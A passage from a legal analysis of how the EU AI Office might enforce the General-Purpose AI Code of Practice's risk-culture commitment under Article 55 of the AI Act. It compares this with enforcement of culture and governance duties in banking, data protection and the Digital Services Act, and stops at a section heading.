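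The legislators did not extend these powers to models. The AI Office can therefore probably enter OpenAI's European offices to investigate ChatGPT, but not to investigate how OpenAI manages the systemic risks of the underlying model. This is strange, since the Act treats the most advanced models as a source of risk to society as a whole.

The AI Office might try to use an inspection of a system to learn about the company's governance. The inspecting officials may examine any material relevant to their task, and Article 75a(8) allows the AI Office to use what it collects "only for the purpose of this Regulation", which means the whole AI Act, including the duties for models. If officials investigating ChatGPT's transparency found a memo about an ignored safety warning, they could argue that they may use it in a case under Article 55.

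But they could not go looking for it. Each inspection has a stated subject and purpose, and a company could challenge a search that went beyond them. In competition cases, the Court of Justice lets the Commission open a new inquiry based on a document it found by chance. But in 2015 the Court annulled two inspection decisions against the German railway company Deutsche Bahn, because the Commission had told its officials about a separate suspicion before the first inspection. If officials used an inspection of a chatbot to investigate risk culture, it would probably fail for the same reason.

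The rules for high-risk AI systems offer a more direct route. Article 17 requires providers of these systems to have a quality management system, including an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. If a model developer also sold, say, a high-risk recruitment tool built on its own model, the AI Office could inspect how it had assigned those responsibilities. But the Omnibus postponed these rules until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, they would cover the governance of the recruitment tool and would not directly address systemic risk.

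Location limits all of these options. The officials may enter only premises in the EU, whereas most leading developers make their decisions in California. Mistral AI, which is based in Paris, would be far more exposed than its American competitors. European offices may still give officials access to files stored elsewhere. During an inspection under the EU's foreign subsidies law, the Commission demanded the emails of a Chinese company's European staff, which were stored on servers in China. In 2024, the president of the General Court refused to suspend the inspection. But access to files would not reveal a conversation between executives in San Francisco that nobody wrote down.

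### Proposals to place EU experts inside AI companies

In October 2026, Hungary's government proposed going further than occasional inspections. Its informal discussion paper suggested a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. Bede (2026) reports in *Tanács Zoltán* that these experts could join companies during development and testing, assess risks and, if necessary, slow down or stop work on a model they consider dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, promoted the idea again at a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December. He argued that companies' voluntary promises were not enough and that the EU should seek an international agreement.

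Experts who worked in a company every day could observe its culture directly. They would see whether engineers speak openly in front of the head of research, and whether the company delays a launch when a test goes badly. Staff could also approach them without filing a formal report. But the experts might come to depend on the goodwill of the people they supervise, and managers could hold difficult conversations without them.

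The proposal would almost certainly need new legislation. The current Act largely excludes research and testing before release, so it gives the EU no general power to stop a company from developing a model. The EU also could not send officials into a laboratory in California without the consent of the company and probably the US government, which helps explain why Tanács wants an international agreement.

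Staffing would also be difficult. Teams of five at each of 5 to 15 providers would require 25 to 75 experts, while Pisonero Hernández reported that the AI Office's whole safety unit had about 40 staff.

Outside evaluators may get voluntary access sooner. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic has committed to letting them work inside the company. She adds that it did so only days after withholding a model from the UK's AI Security Institute before release, and that companies should not be free to decide such matters alone. The registration form for the European Commission's *European AI Office workshop on embedded evaluations of GPAI models* shows that the AI Office is also exploring placing evaluators inside companies.

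Such evaluators' contracts would determine how much they could reveal about a company's risk culture. If a company gives them access only to its models, they will learn little more about its managers than the Commission's own testers would. They would need permission to attend release meetings, read written objections and tell the AI Office what they learned.

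## Whether a vague culture promise can support a finding of noncompliance

The Commission probably could not fine a company merely for having an unhealthy risk culture, except in an extreme case. It would have a much better chance if the company had also assessed or mitigated a systemic risk badly and evidence about its culture helped prove it.

### An infringement of the Act

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently "infringed the relevant provisions of this Regulation". The Code is not part of the Act, so a decision that cited only Measure 8.3 would have no legal basis, however clearly the company had broken its promise. The Commission would have to cite an article of the Act, and the only plausible one for risk culture is Article 55(1)(b), the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

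For certain AI systems, the law provides for a decision that establishes noncompliance, with or without a fine. The AI Office must publish these decisions, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law provides no equivalent for models. The Commission also has no general power to order a company to comply with Article 55, because the compliance power on the European Commission's *Article 93* page covers only Articles 53 and 54. A final finding about systemic risk will therefore normally be part of a decision to fine the company.

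Before that decision, the company may answer the Commission's preliminary findings with up to 50 pages of observations, plus annexes, under the European Commission's implementing regulation. If the Commission sees no grounds for a fine, it closes the case by a decision. It can reopen the case if the company misled it or the model's risks change significantly.

The implementing regulation also allows interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on the basis of a prima facie finding. The Commission can order them only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A poor culture would rarely meet this standard by itself, but a memo showing that managers had hidden a dangerous test result might.

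The Commission might also be able to declare an infringement without imposing a fine. In a 1983 case about the German performers' rights society GVL, the Court of Justice held that the Commission's powers to end and punish competition infringements implied a power to declare one, if it had a legitimate interest in doing so. Clarifying whether Article 55 covers risk culture could be such an interest. But the analogy is imperfect, because the Commission has no general power to order a company to end an infringement of Article 55.

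### From the Code to the Act

The argument for a finding based on culture starts with Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". This phrase does not limit mitigation to technical safeguards. Safeguards also depend on people to order tests, read the results and delay a release if necessary.

Recital 114 supports this broad reading. It refers to accountability and governance processes, which shows that legislators had the company's organisation in mind as well as the model.

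The step from governance to culture depends on the Code. The glossary in the European Commission's edition counts Commitment 8 among the governance mitigations for systemic risk. The Commission also treats the Code as a means of meeting providers' legal duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and says most of the relevant companies are implementing it "to this end".

The Code ties the word "appropriate" to what systemic risk requires, which gives the vague promise some content. Under the Code's first recital, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state-of-the-art. The AI Office can therefore ask whether the company's measures would make its head of research more likely to take a well-founded warning seriously. A rule that the head of research must answer written objections before a release might do so, while a poster about openness would not.

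Signatories accept in the Code's recitals that they should interpret all its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A reading of Measure 8.3 that let a company ignore it entirely without consequence would be hard to reconcile with that purpose. DG CNECT also treats the measure as a requirement.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also provides factual support, listing organisational culture among the things that affect risk management. On this view, a company that does nothing about its culture neglects something that influences all its other safeguards.

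The Commission could make a simpler argument from the words "including their sources" in Article 55(1)(b). The Code defines a source of systemic risk as any factor that might give rise to such a risk, alone or with others, and a reckless management team could fit that definition. But the drafters' long list of sources, which includes a model's capabilities, its tendency to deceive and weak infrastructure security, does not mention bad management. The list is not exhaustive, but a court would probably still find the argument strained, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to a model's high-impact capabilities.

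### Objections and replies

The Commission would enforce Article 55 and cite the Code as evidence of what informed companies considered appropriate. A company's lawyers would object that the Code is voluntary and that signing it does not turn its promises into law. This is correct, but the Commission would not need to enforce the Code itself.

This reply implies that Meta must promote a healthy risk culture just as OpenAI must, even though Meta never signed the Code of Practice, because Article 55 is the same for every provider of a model with systemic risk. The Commission could avoid this awkward result by arguing that Article 55 requires only governance good enough to manage the risks, and that Measure 8.3 describes part of one way to achieve it. A signatory could then neglect culture without breaking the law if its governance was otherwise adequate.

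The lawyers would next object that the independent experts who wrote the glossary had no power to widen a statute. The glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions if the two conflict. The Act does not define mitigation, so there is no direct conflict, but the Court of Justice would interpret the word for itself. Recital 114 also has limited force, because the Court held in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) that a recital is not binding and cannot justify a reading clearly contrary to the wording of an article.

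The Commission could answer that it is using these texts to interpret a broad word, which EU law allows. In *Grimaldi* (1989), the Court held that national courts must take the Commission's non-binding recommendations into account when they help to interpret binding rules. The Code is not such a recommendation, but the Act provides for codes and the Commission has assessed this one as adequate, so a court would probably give it some weight.

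The glossary's weight depends on what the Commission uses it to prove. Recital 114 is enough to show that mitigation includes governance processes, but only the glossary extends mitigation to culture, which concerns how people behave within those processes. The Code is also not entirely consistent about what counts as mitigation. Measure 1.2 requires signatories to implement mitigations continuously, including governance, but it calls only for safety or security mitigations when a company finds a model's risks unacceptable. The drafters evidently did not think that a better culture could make such a model acceptable.

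A company could also argue that it need not meet any particular indicator, because the seven in Measure 8.3 are examples joined by "and/or". This is a good defence for a company that has no staff survey but trains its managers and records how they answer objections. It is much weaker for a company that has nothing to show, because the sentence before the indicators is not optional.

The word "promote" raises a similar issue because it creates only a duty of effort, though a company can still breach that duty by making no effort or an obviously inadequate one. This makes the Commission's task easier in one way, because it can compare what the company did with the effort the risks required instead of measuring how healthy the culture is.

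By the same logic, a scandal alone would not establish noncompliance. In a 2023 data protection case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a breach does not by itself prove that security measures were inappropriate. Likewise, a company could take sensible measures and still employ a manager who bullies a safety researcher.

Other companies' practices offer the Commission limited help. The Code defines best practice as what providers accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Yet *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that 8 of 12 companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. Anthropic earned 50% for mandatory security training, which is only part of risk culture. Companies may do more than they publish, and some have probably improved since December 2025. But if most of the industry has barely written anything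 about risk culture, a signatory can plausibly argue that no accepted practice exists.

The lack of an accepted practice would not completely excuse the company. An entire industry can neglect a necessary precaution, and the Code's definition of "appropriate" does not limit companies to what their competitors already do. But without an accepted practice, it is harder to show that the company should have known what was expected of it.

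### Legal certainty

The most serious objection is that EU law requires penalties to be foreseeable. In *Könecke*, a 1984 case about agricultural aid, the Court of Justice held that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. Article 55 does not mention culture, and Measure 8.3 does not explain what makes a culture healthy.

The Court has nevertheless accepted vague terms in laws that carry penalties. In *Intertanko* (2008), shipping organisations challenged a directive that required member states to penalise pollution caused by "serious negligence", a term the directive did not define. The Court upheld the directive. It noted that national legal systems already used the concept, and explained that serious negligence meant a patent breach of a duty of care that the person could and should have met. Such a law is clear enough if people can work out what they may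 be punished for, if necessary with the help of court judgments.

*AC-Treuhand* (2015) is even more useful to the Commission. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, had organised meetings for two cartels of chemical producers without selling any of their products itself. It argued that it could not have foreseen a fine, because the competition rules did not clearly cover consultants. The Court disagreed, holding that a rule can be foreseeable even if a company needs legal advice to understand it, and that professionals must take special care in assessing the risks of their business.

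Providers of the most advanced models have all the legal advice they need, and some of it was public as early as 2025. In its briefing *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the law firm Paul, Weiss warned of "a lack of clarity" about the risk frameworks in the Code. It advised companies to consider carefully what to implement as best practice, particularly because the Act imposes its own duties. A company can cite the warning as proof that the rules were unclear, but the Commission can cite the advice as proof that companies knew they had to look beyond the letter of the Code.

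These cases are only partly comparable, because national courts had long experience with negligence, and anyone who organises secret meetings for a cartel has reason to suspect that something is wrong. There is no similar body of law on what a healthy risk culture means at an AI company, and a manager who rewards quick releases may honestly believe this is compatible with safety. The Court would therefore probably accept a fine for an obvious failure, such as ignoring risk culture altogether, but not for a survey with a poor response rate or a bonus scheme that put slightly too much weight on deadlines.

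A signature helps the Commission on foreseeability, because a company that signed a text listing governance as a risk mitigation can hardly claim surprise when the AI Office treats it as one. But the company's consent cannot create a power to punish that the Act does not contain. The Court would still have to decide whether Article 55 covers culture at all, and the signature would count for very little in that decision.

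The Commission can reduce the uncertainty by explaining its reading before it punishes anyone. It could publish guidelines, or write to a company about which omissions it considers incompatible with Article 55. A company that changed nothing for another year would then have trouble claiming it didn't know. The first fine could also be small. When the Commission first fined AC-Treuhand for helping a cartel, in 2003, it set the amount at €1,000 because its approach was new. A few years later, it fined the company €348,000 in the case that went to the Court of Justice.

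Demanding too much precision also has drawbacks. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the wide discretion the Act leaves to providers could weaken the limits it places on AI agents. If vague wording always protected a company, legislators could never regulate a fast-changing technology through general duties. However, Article 55 is already such a general duty, and the culture measure makes it even vaguer.

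### Breach, evidence and aggravating factor

The Commission could use the same facts about a company's culture in different ways, and each requires different proof.

| Use of the facts | What the Commission would have to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Culture as a breach in itself | The company took no adequate measures on culture, and such measures were necessary to mitigate systemic risk | Article 55 does not mention culture |
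| Culture as evidence of another breach | The company assessed or mitigated a particular risk inadequately, and its conduct towards staff helps to show this | There must be a flawed assessment or safeguard |
| Culture as an aggravating factor | The company infringed the Act, and its culture made the infringement more serious or longer | It has no effect without a separate infringement |

Using culture as evidence is by far the most practical approach. Suppose a company concluded that its model could not help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Two of its biologists had objected in writing that the test was too easy to pass, and a vice-president had removed their comments from the file. Without needing a theory of healthy risk culture, the Commission could argue that the assessment was inadequate because the company had ignored relevant evidence. The deleted comments would help prove that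 the company knew about the problem.

Here the Code would serve mainly as background. It would explain why the AI Office looked for written objections and make it harder for the company to claim that such objections were irrelevant to assessing risk. The finding itself would rest on Article 55(1)(b) and on a specific failure, which makes it far more likely to survive in court.

The facts could also affect the size of the fine. Under Article 101, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and must take account of commitments made in a code of practice. The article does not specify whether these commitments should raise or lower the fine. The Commission could reasonably reduce the fine for a signatory that kept its promises on culture but still made a mistake, and refuse that reduction to one that broke them. Raising the fine because of a broken promise is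 more debatable, since companies that never signed would escape the increase.

The Commission would also have to avoid counting the same conduct twice. If the deleted comments were the main proof of the inadequate assessment, the company could object to a higher fine based on them. Evidence that managers had treated other warnings the same way for two years would better justify a higher fine, because it concerns how long the problem lasted and how widespread it was.

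Duration also affects the time limit for a fine, because the five-year period starts when continuing conduct ends. Unlike a single dismissal, a practice of suppressing objections may continue through many releases, so a company could face a fine for the practice even after the time limit for its first known instance has passed.

### Exposure with and without a signature

If promises about culture can be used against signatories, companies may wonder whether not signing the Code would have been safer. A company that doesn't sign makes no such promises, but it has to prove more, because Article 55(2), reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires providers who "do not adhere" to a code to show other adequate means of compliance.

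| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Article 55 | Article 55 |
| Specific promise on culture | Yes | No |
| Usual starting point for the AI Office | Whether the company follows the Code | Whether the company's own methods are adequate |
| What it has to show on governance | That it keeps its commitments, or achieves the same by other means | That it has adequate governance of its own design |
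| Likely defence | "We followed the Code" | "We chose another method that works" |
| Main weakness on culture | The AI Office can compare conduct with a written promise | The company has no agreed standard to rely on |

A non-signatory cannot dismiss culture as irrelevant to its compliance. If its chosen method of compliance relies on staff reporting dangerous test results, the AI Office can ask why staff would feel safe reporting them. In Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, lawyers at William Fry say that the final Code leaves key questions unanswered. On culture, though, non-signatories do not face much more uncertainty than signatories, who also lack a clear standard.

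The duty to demonstrate compliance may be a separate basis for a finding of noncompliance. A company that cannot show adequate means of managing systemic risk arguably infringes Article 55(2), even if the Commission cannot prove that any risk assessment was wrong. The same could apply to a signatory that stops following the Code, if "adhere" means following the Code and not just signing it.

The provider would object that this makes it prove its own innocence. The Court of Justice applies the presumption of innocence in competition cases that can end in fines, and probably would here. But the presumption of innocence allows some shifts in the burden of proof. In *Spector Photo* (2009), a case about insider dealing, the Court accepted a presumption against traders who held inside information, provided they could rebut it. A provider could rebut the suspicion of poor governance by showing how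 it made its decisions. It would not have to prove that it had a healthy risk culture, because Article 55(2) concerns only the duties in Article 55(1).

Signatories have another advantage, because the Commission announced that it would focus on their adherence to the Code when supervising them. The Court held in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005) that the Commission may not, without good reason, depart from rules of conduct it has published. A signatory that had followed the whole Code could therefore argue that the Commission should not suddenly demand something else. This protection is weakest for Measure 8.3, since a company cannot know for certain when it has done enough.

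Signing probably raises a company's exposure on culture a little, mainly because the AI Office then has a promise to ask about. But it probably lowers the company's risk across Article 55 as a whole, since a signatory does not have to design and defend its own method for every duty. A company that refused to sign just to avoid the culture measure would lose this substantial benefit to avoid a weak obligation.

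### A company that did nothing about culture

Three invented companies show how the argument might work in practice. Each is a large signatory that has placed a model with systemic risk on the EU market. The events take place in 2027 because the Commission probably could not fine conduct that ended before August 2026, when its power to impose fines took effect.

The first company, Alder, has never done anything to promote a healthy risk culture. It has no relevant training, survey or reporting channel, and staff have no agreed way to challenge a release. Its Framework does not mention risk culture. When the AI Office requests the relevant records, Alder truthfully replies that there are none.

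Alder's own reply proves that it broke its promise under Measure 8.3. To find an infringement of Article 55(1)(b), the Commission would also have to show that Alder needed to address culture to mitigate its risks. Much would depend on the rest of the company's governance. If an independent risk officer examines every release, the board reads the officer's reports and the company's tests are sound, Alder could argue that it manages systemic risk well by other means.

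The Commission would then have a weak case for a fine. After a series of meetings, Alder would probably add a section to its Framework and perhaps run its first staff survey. Until then, the AI Office might stop relying on Alder's account of how it manages risk and ask for more evidence.

The case changes if Alder also has no independent risk officer, no board oversight and no record of why it released its models, because none of the accountability and governance processes in recital 114 would then exist. The Commission could find that Alder had failed to take even basic organisational measures against systemic risk and could not demonstrate any alternative. The lack of measures on culture would be part of that finding. This is probably the closest the Commission could come to punishing a poor culture in itself, and even then it would be wise to base its decision on the missing governance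 as a whole.

### A company that skipped its staff survey

Birch promised in its Framework to survey its staff anonymously every spring, but it ran no survey in the spring of 2027. Signatories commit under Measure 1.2 to implement the processes and measures in their Frameworks, so Birch has departed from the Code. This is simple to prove because the Framework contains the promise and the company has no results for that spring.

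Birch almost certainly did not infringe the Act by skipping the survey. The Code does not require a yearly survey, though Birch chose to promise one. If every broken promise in a Framework infringed Article 55, companies with detailed Frameworks would face more fines than those with vague ones, and lawyers would quickly remove anything specific. The Commission would have to show that the survey was necessary to mitigate a systemic risk, which it is unlikely to be able to do for a single missed survey.

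Birch's next steps matter more. If it recorded in its next Framework assessment that it had postponed the survey during a merger, and held the survey in the autumn, the AI Office would have little reason to do more than check the results. Birch may still hesitate to record the omission. The Code's recitals state that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but they contain no similar assurance for a company that records a departure from its Framework.

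The case would be simplest if Birch instead claimed, in reply to a formal request, that the spring survey took place, because the Commission could then fine it for supplying misleading information without deciding anything about culture.

A more troubling case would be an internal email showing that a trial survey had found that most of the safety team were afraid to speak, and that an executive had cancelled the full survey to avoid a record of this. The email would suggest that Birch had failed to take appropriate measures to ensure a balanced approach among the people responsible for risk, though it would still not prove that the company had assessed a model's risks badly. The AI Office would have good reason to examine the latest release decisions, where it might find an infringement of Article 55.

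### A company that dismissed a whistleblower

An engineer at the third company, Cedar, reports to the AI Office that a model can help users attack power grids. Cedar finds out and dismisses the engineer two weeks later. This is the most shocking of the three cases, but the Commission might still struggle to fine Cedar for the dismissal.

If the engineer works in the EU, Cedar has probably broken the national law that implements the EU's whistleblower directive. A national court would hear that case, and Cedar would have to prove it had another reason for the dismissal. The Commission could not rely on this burden of proof rule in its own proceedings. It would need evidence that whoever decided on the dismissal knew of the report and acted because of it, such as messages between the engineer's manager and the legal department.

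Article 87 of the AI Act probably does not help the Commission either. It extends the directive's protection to whistleblowers but does not itself impose a duty on providers, so it would be hard for the Commission to punish the dismissal under Article 101 as an infringement of Article 87.

The remaining duty is to mitigate systemic risks. The dismissal is strong evidence against Cedar under Measure 8.3, whose indicators include not retaliating against people who inform authorities. The Commission could argue that punishing one engineer discourages others from reporting dangers, so the company learns less about its own models. This argument is plausible, but it may not be enough to show that Cedar failed to mitigate a particular risk. One manager may have acted against company policy. The argument would be much stronger if executives had approved the dismissal, or if several people had lost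 their jobs after similar reports.

The most promising investigation would start with what the engineer reported. Suppose the Commission evaluates the model and confirms that it can help attack power grids, and internal documents show that Cedar knew this but left it out of its Model Report. The Commission could then find that Cedar had failed to assess and mitigate a systemic risk. The dismissal would help prove that Cedar knew of the danger, and would probably make the infringement more serious. Cedar would likely face a substantial fine, but for how it handled the risk and not for its culture as such.

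If the engineer had reasonable grounds for the report but was mistaken, a national court could still rule against Cedar and award compensation. But if the model was safe and Cedar had assessed it carefully, the Commission would probably have no infringement of the AI Act to act on, even though Cedar had broken its promise and treated the engineer badly.

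## How other regulators have enforced duties about culture and governance

Banks, online platforms and organisations that hold personal data have had open-ended duties for longer than AI providers have. Regulators have enforced those duties, sometimes with large penalties, but nearly every case began with a specific failure, such as late reports of cash deposits or a careless risk assessment. Bank supervisors have come closest to penalising a poor culture in itself, using powers that the AI Office does not have.

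### Risk culture in EU banking

EU banking law deals with culture in much the same way as the AI Act. Article 74 of the Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to have "robust governance arrangements", with clear lines of responsibility and effective processes for managing risk, but does not mention culture. Only recital 54 calls for a sound risk culture at all levels of a bank.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that writes common standards for bank supervision, has issued guidelines on internal governance that list four elements of a sound risk culture: the tone set by management, accountability, open communication and challenge, and incentives. Three of these match the first three indicators in Measure 8.3, so the Code's drafters probably borrowed from banking. The guidelines have more legal force than the Code because banks must "make every effort" to comply with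 them.

The European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014. Its yearly review of each bank covers governance and risk management, according to the ECB's *Draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024). The law firm Covington (2024) explained that the ECB saw weaknesses in these areas as early warnings of trouble, or even its root cause, and that the ECB thought banks had made too little progress. When it presented the draft, the ECB (2024) said it would use all its supervisory tools where banks had not fixed the problems it had found.

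Two years later, the ECB (2026) decided to replace the draft guide with a report, due in early 2027, that will contain only good practices. In *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision*, Elderson (2026), vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, attributes the change to more than 1,000 comments on the draft and to the EBA's ongoing revision of its own guidelines. He adds that supervisors should not react just because a bank departs from a guide. A bank can comply fully with the law without adopting any of the good practices if its own practices suit its risks better.

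The AI Office could likewise use the seven indicators in Measure 8.3 as a starting point for asking how managers learn of problems.

The ECB can leave culture loosely defined because it doesn't have to prove an infringement before it acts. Under Article 16 of the regulation that gave it its supervisory role, it can intervene if a bank's arrangements do not ensure sound management of its risks. It may then demand more capital, order changes to governance, limit bonuses or remove a member of the management body.

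### Commonwealth Bank's extra capital

Australia provides the clearest example of a regulator acting on culture. In August 2017, its financial intelligence agency sued Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest lender, for repeatedly breaching money-laundering law, including by reporting more than 53,000 large cash deposits late. On 28 August, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, announced an inquiry into the bank's governance, culture and accountability (APRA, 2018).

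A panel of three outsiders read internal documents and interviewed directors and staff to explain why things had gone wrong at Commonwealth Bank. It did not have to prove that the bank had broken a particular rule. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success 'Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018) quotes the panel's finding of "a widespread sense of complacency" from the top down. The panel believed that years of financial success had made the bank less alert to risk.

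APRA responded by adding A$1 billion (about US$753 million at the time) to the bank's minimum capital requirement. The bank kept the money, unlike with a fine, but had to fund more of its business with shareholders' capital, which lowers returns. The add-on cut the bank's core capital ratio, which compares that capital with its risks, by 0.27 percentage points to 9.8%, according to Risk.net's *Commonwealth Bank hit by A$1bn op risk add-on*.

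The bank also gave APRA an enforceable undertaking, a promise that APRA could ask a court to enforce. The bank had 60 days to agree a plan with deadlines and a responsible executive for each action (Commonwealth Bank, 2018). An independent reviewer would report to APRA every three months. The plan had to respond to all of the panel's recommendations, which numbered 35 (MinterEllison, *Final APRA report into CBA culture released*, 2018).

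The plan let APRA check whether the bank had completed each action on time, which was easier than measuring complacency. APRA halved the add-on in November 2020 because of the bank's progress (APRA, 2020), and Commonwealth Bank (2021) reported that it had completed the remedial work by the end of September 2021. APRA lifted the rest of the add-on a year later.

The bank paid a A$700 million penalty for breaching anti-money-laundering law. The extra capital it had to hold was a response to its governance and culture, but APRA would probably not have started the inquiry without the lawsuit and other scandals.

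### The Barclays chief executive and the anonymous letter

In June 2016, a Barclays board member received an anonymous letter signed "John Q. Public". The writer, who claimed to be a shareholder, raised concerns about a recent hire and about how Jes Staley, the bank's chief executive, had dealt with that person's history at a previous employer. Days later, a second letter arrived, supposedly from Barclays employees, raising similar concerns.

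The *Final Notice* (2018) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, describes what Staley did next. On 28 June, he asked the bank's security team to identify the author of the first letter. The next day, senior colleagues told him that the letter might count as a whistleblower's report and advised him not to pursue it. He stopped, but after a phone call with the compliance department on 8 July, he wrongly concluded that the letter no longer had that status.

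Staley then told the security team that he had clearance to continue. Contacts in the United States found out when and where someone had bought the postage, and the team tried to get video footage of the purchase but never identified the author. The board learned of the search in early 2017 and informed the regulators.

The rule that Staley broke is at least as vague as Measure 8.3. It required him to act with "due skill, care and diligence", which the PRA judged by what a reasonable chief executive would have done in the same circumstances. The PRA reasoned that such a person would have seen the conflict of interest in investigating a complaint about himself and would have explicitly asked compliance before resuming the search. It could show what Staley had done from dated instructions, a text message and the advice he had received, and it did not have to assess the culture of Barclays as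 a whole.

The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the other main financial regulator, each set a penalty of 10% of Staley's relevant annual income, which was about £4.6 million. He paid £642,430 after a 30% discount for settling early. According to the FCA, the combined fine would otherwise have been £917,800. The Bank of England called this the first case the two regulators had brought under the Senior Managers Regime, which makes senior bankers personally accountable.

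When the PRA decided how serious the breach was, it took into account possible damage to Barclays' whistleblowing culture. The search for the author had failed and had caused the bank no financial loss, but identifying the author could have deterred future whistleblowers.

According to the Law Gazette, the British regulators required Barclays to report every year on how it handled whistleblowing, with personal attestations from senior managers. They did not fine the bank itself, but New York's financial regulator fined it $15 million in December 2018 for governance failures connected with the episode.

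The AI Act allows fines against providers but not against their managers. If the head of an AI company tried to identify a whistleblower, the Commission could use this as evidence against the company but could not punish the person. British regulators can also ban individuals from senior roles. A tribunal upheld such a ban on Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, over a misleading letter the bank had sent to the FCA (FCA, *Final Notice*, 2025).

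### How courts judge "appropriate" measures in data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to protect personal data with "appropriate technical and organisational measures". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained how to apply this phrase in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency. The attackers had obtained the data of more than 6 million people, and some of it appeared online. One victim sued for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone would misuse her data.

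Under the judgment, a court first identifies the risks and their possible consequences, including how likely and severe they are. It then checks whether the organisation's measures suit those risks, given the state of the art and the cost. The court must examine what the measures contain, how the organisation applied them and what effect they had in practice, not only how the organisation intended to meet its duty. An expert's report is not always necessary, and the court cannot treat one as automatically decisive.

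This method would work well for Commitment 8, which also calls for "appropriate" measures. A policy that invites staff to challenge release decisions would count for little if no manager had ever answered a challenge.

The Court also held that the organisation must prove that its measures were appropriate. The GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating their compliance, and victims would rarely win if they had to prove what had gone wrong inside an organisation's computer systems. The Court left it to the Bulgarian courts to decide whether the agency had met this burden.

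The Commission could not apply this rule directly to an AI company, because the AI Act has no equally general principle of accountability. The judgment also concerned a claim for damages rather than proceedings that can end in a fine.

### Systemic risk on online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closest match to Article 55 of the AI Act. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services and to mitigate those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The Commission enforces both laws, so its decisions on platforms are the best guide to how it might treat AI providers.

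The Commission started with easier cases. On 5 December 2025, in its first noncompliance decision under the DSA, it fined X €120 million for breaching specific transparency duties (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). One violation was the paid blue checkmark, which misled users about who was behind an account.

The Commission has since also found a breach of the systemic-risk duties. On 28 May 2026, it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products on its platform. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* notes that this was the highest DSA fine up to then. The Commission relied heavily on flaws in Temu's 2024 risk assessment.

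In its preliminary findings of July 2025, the Commission said that Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about the industry instead of details about its own marketplace. The Commission compared the assessment with the results of a test in which shoppers bought goods on the site and found many unsafe toys and small electronic devices. It could therefore show that Temu had missed a danger that ordinary buyers would find, without having to define a perfect risk assessment.

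The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the Commission considered the failure particularly serious because risk assessment is a cornerstone of the DSA. The Commission could make the same argument about risk assessment under Article 55. Temu had until 28 August to submit a plan to remedy the breach. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that Temu risks periodic penalties if it does not comply with the Commission's final decision on that plan.

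The Commission came closer to questions of culture in its case against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, described in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 3 December 2026). Meta had identified the risk, which remained largely unchanged over its first four yearly assessments, but according to the Commission the company "failed to learn from previous experiences". A bank supervisor might well call this a poor risk culture. The Commission instead treated it as evidence of inadequate mitigation and suggested remedies such as better training and resources for the people who review advertisements.

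The finding against Meta is preliminary, and the company can still respond. The Commission has also preliminarily found that Temu failed to mitigate the risk of illegal products (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into how X assessed and mitigated the risks of adding the AI tool Grok to its platform (eucrim, *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*).

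Article 41 of the DSA also regulates a platform's internal organisation. Each very large platform must have a compliance function that is independent of its operations and has enough authority and resources. The platform's management body must approve its risk policies at least once a year and devote enough time to them. These duties resemble Measures 8.1 and 8.2 but are legally binding. The fines against X and Temu did not concern these duties, which suggests that the Commission finds it easier to start with what a platform does to its users.

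### Broken promises in consumer law

Under Article 6(2)(b) of Directive 2005/29 on unfair commercial practices, a company that breaks a code it has signed may be engaging in a misleading practice. The commitment must be one that "is not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified", and the company must have told customers that it follows the code. The breach must also be likely to influence an average consumer's decision, for example to buy a subscription.

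A commitment to "promote a healthy risk culture" would almost certainly fail this test. The yearly notice to staff about whistleblower protection is easy to verify, but it is not a firm commitment because the Code lists it only as an example. The duty to define and assign responsibilities under Measure 8.1 would probably pass. Even then, a consumer authority would struggle to show that people chose a chatbot because its developer had assigned those responsibilities, for example by appointing a chief risk officer.

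The directive does not make codes legally binding, and the Court of Justice held in *Bankia* (2018) that member states do not have to do so either. The case concerned a Spanish code for banks dealing with struggling mortgage borrowers.

An AI company could argue by analogy with the directive that EU legislators wanted sanctions only for firm, verifiable promises. The Commission could still rely on Article 55 itself, but the test can help the AI Office decide which parts of a company's Framework to check first. For example, a promise to answer every written objection within ten days is firm and verifiable, even if the Code does not require it.

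### Why bank supervisors can go further

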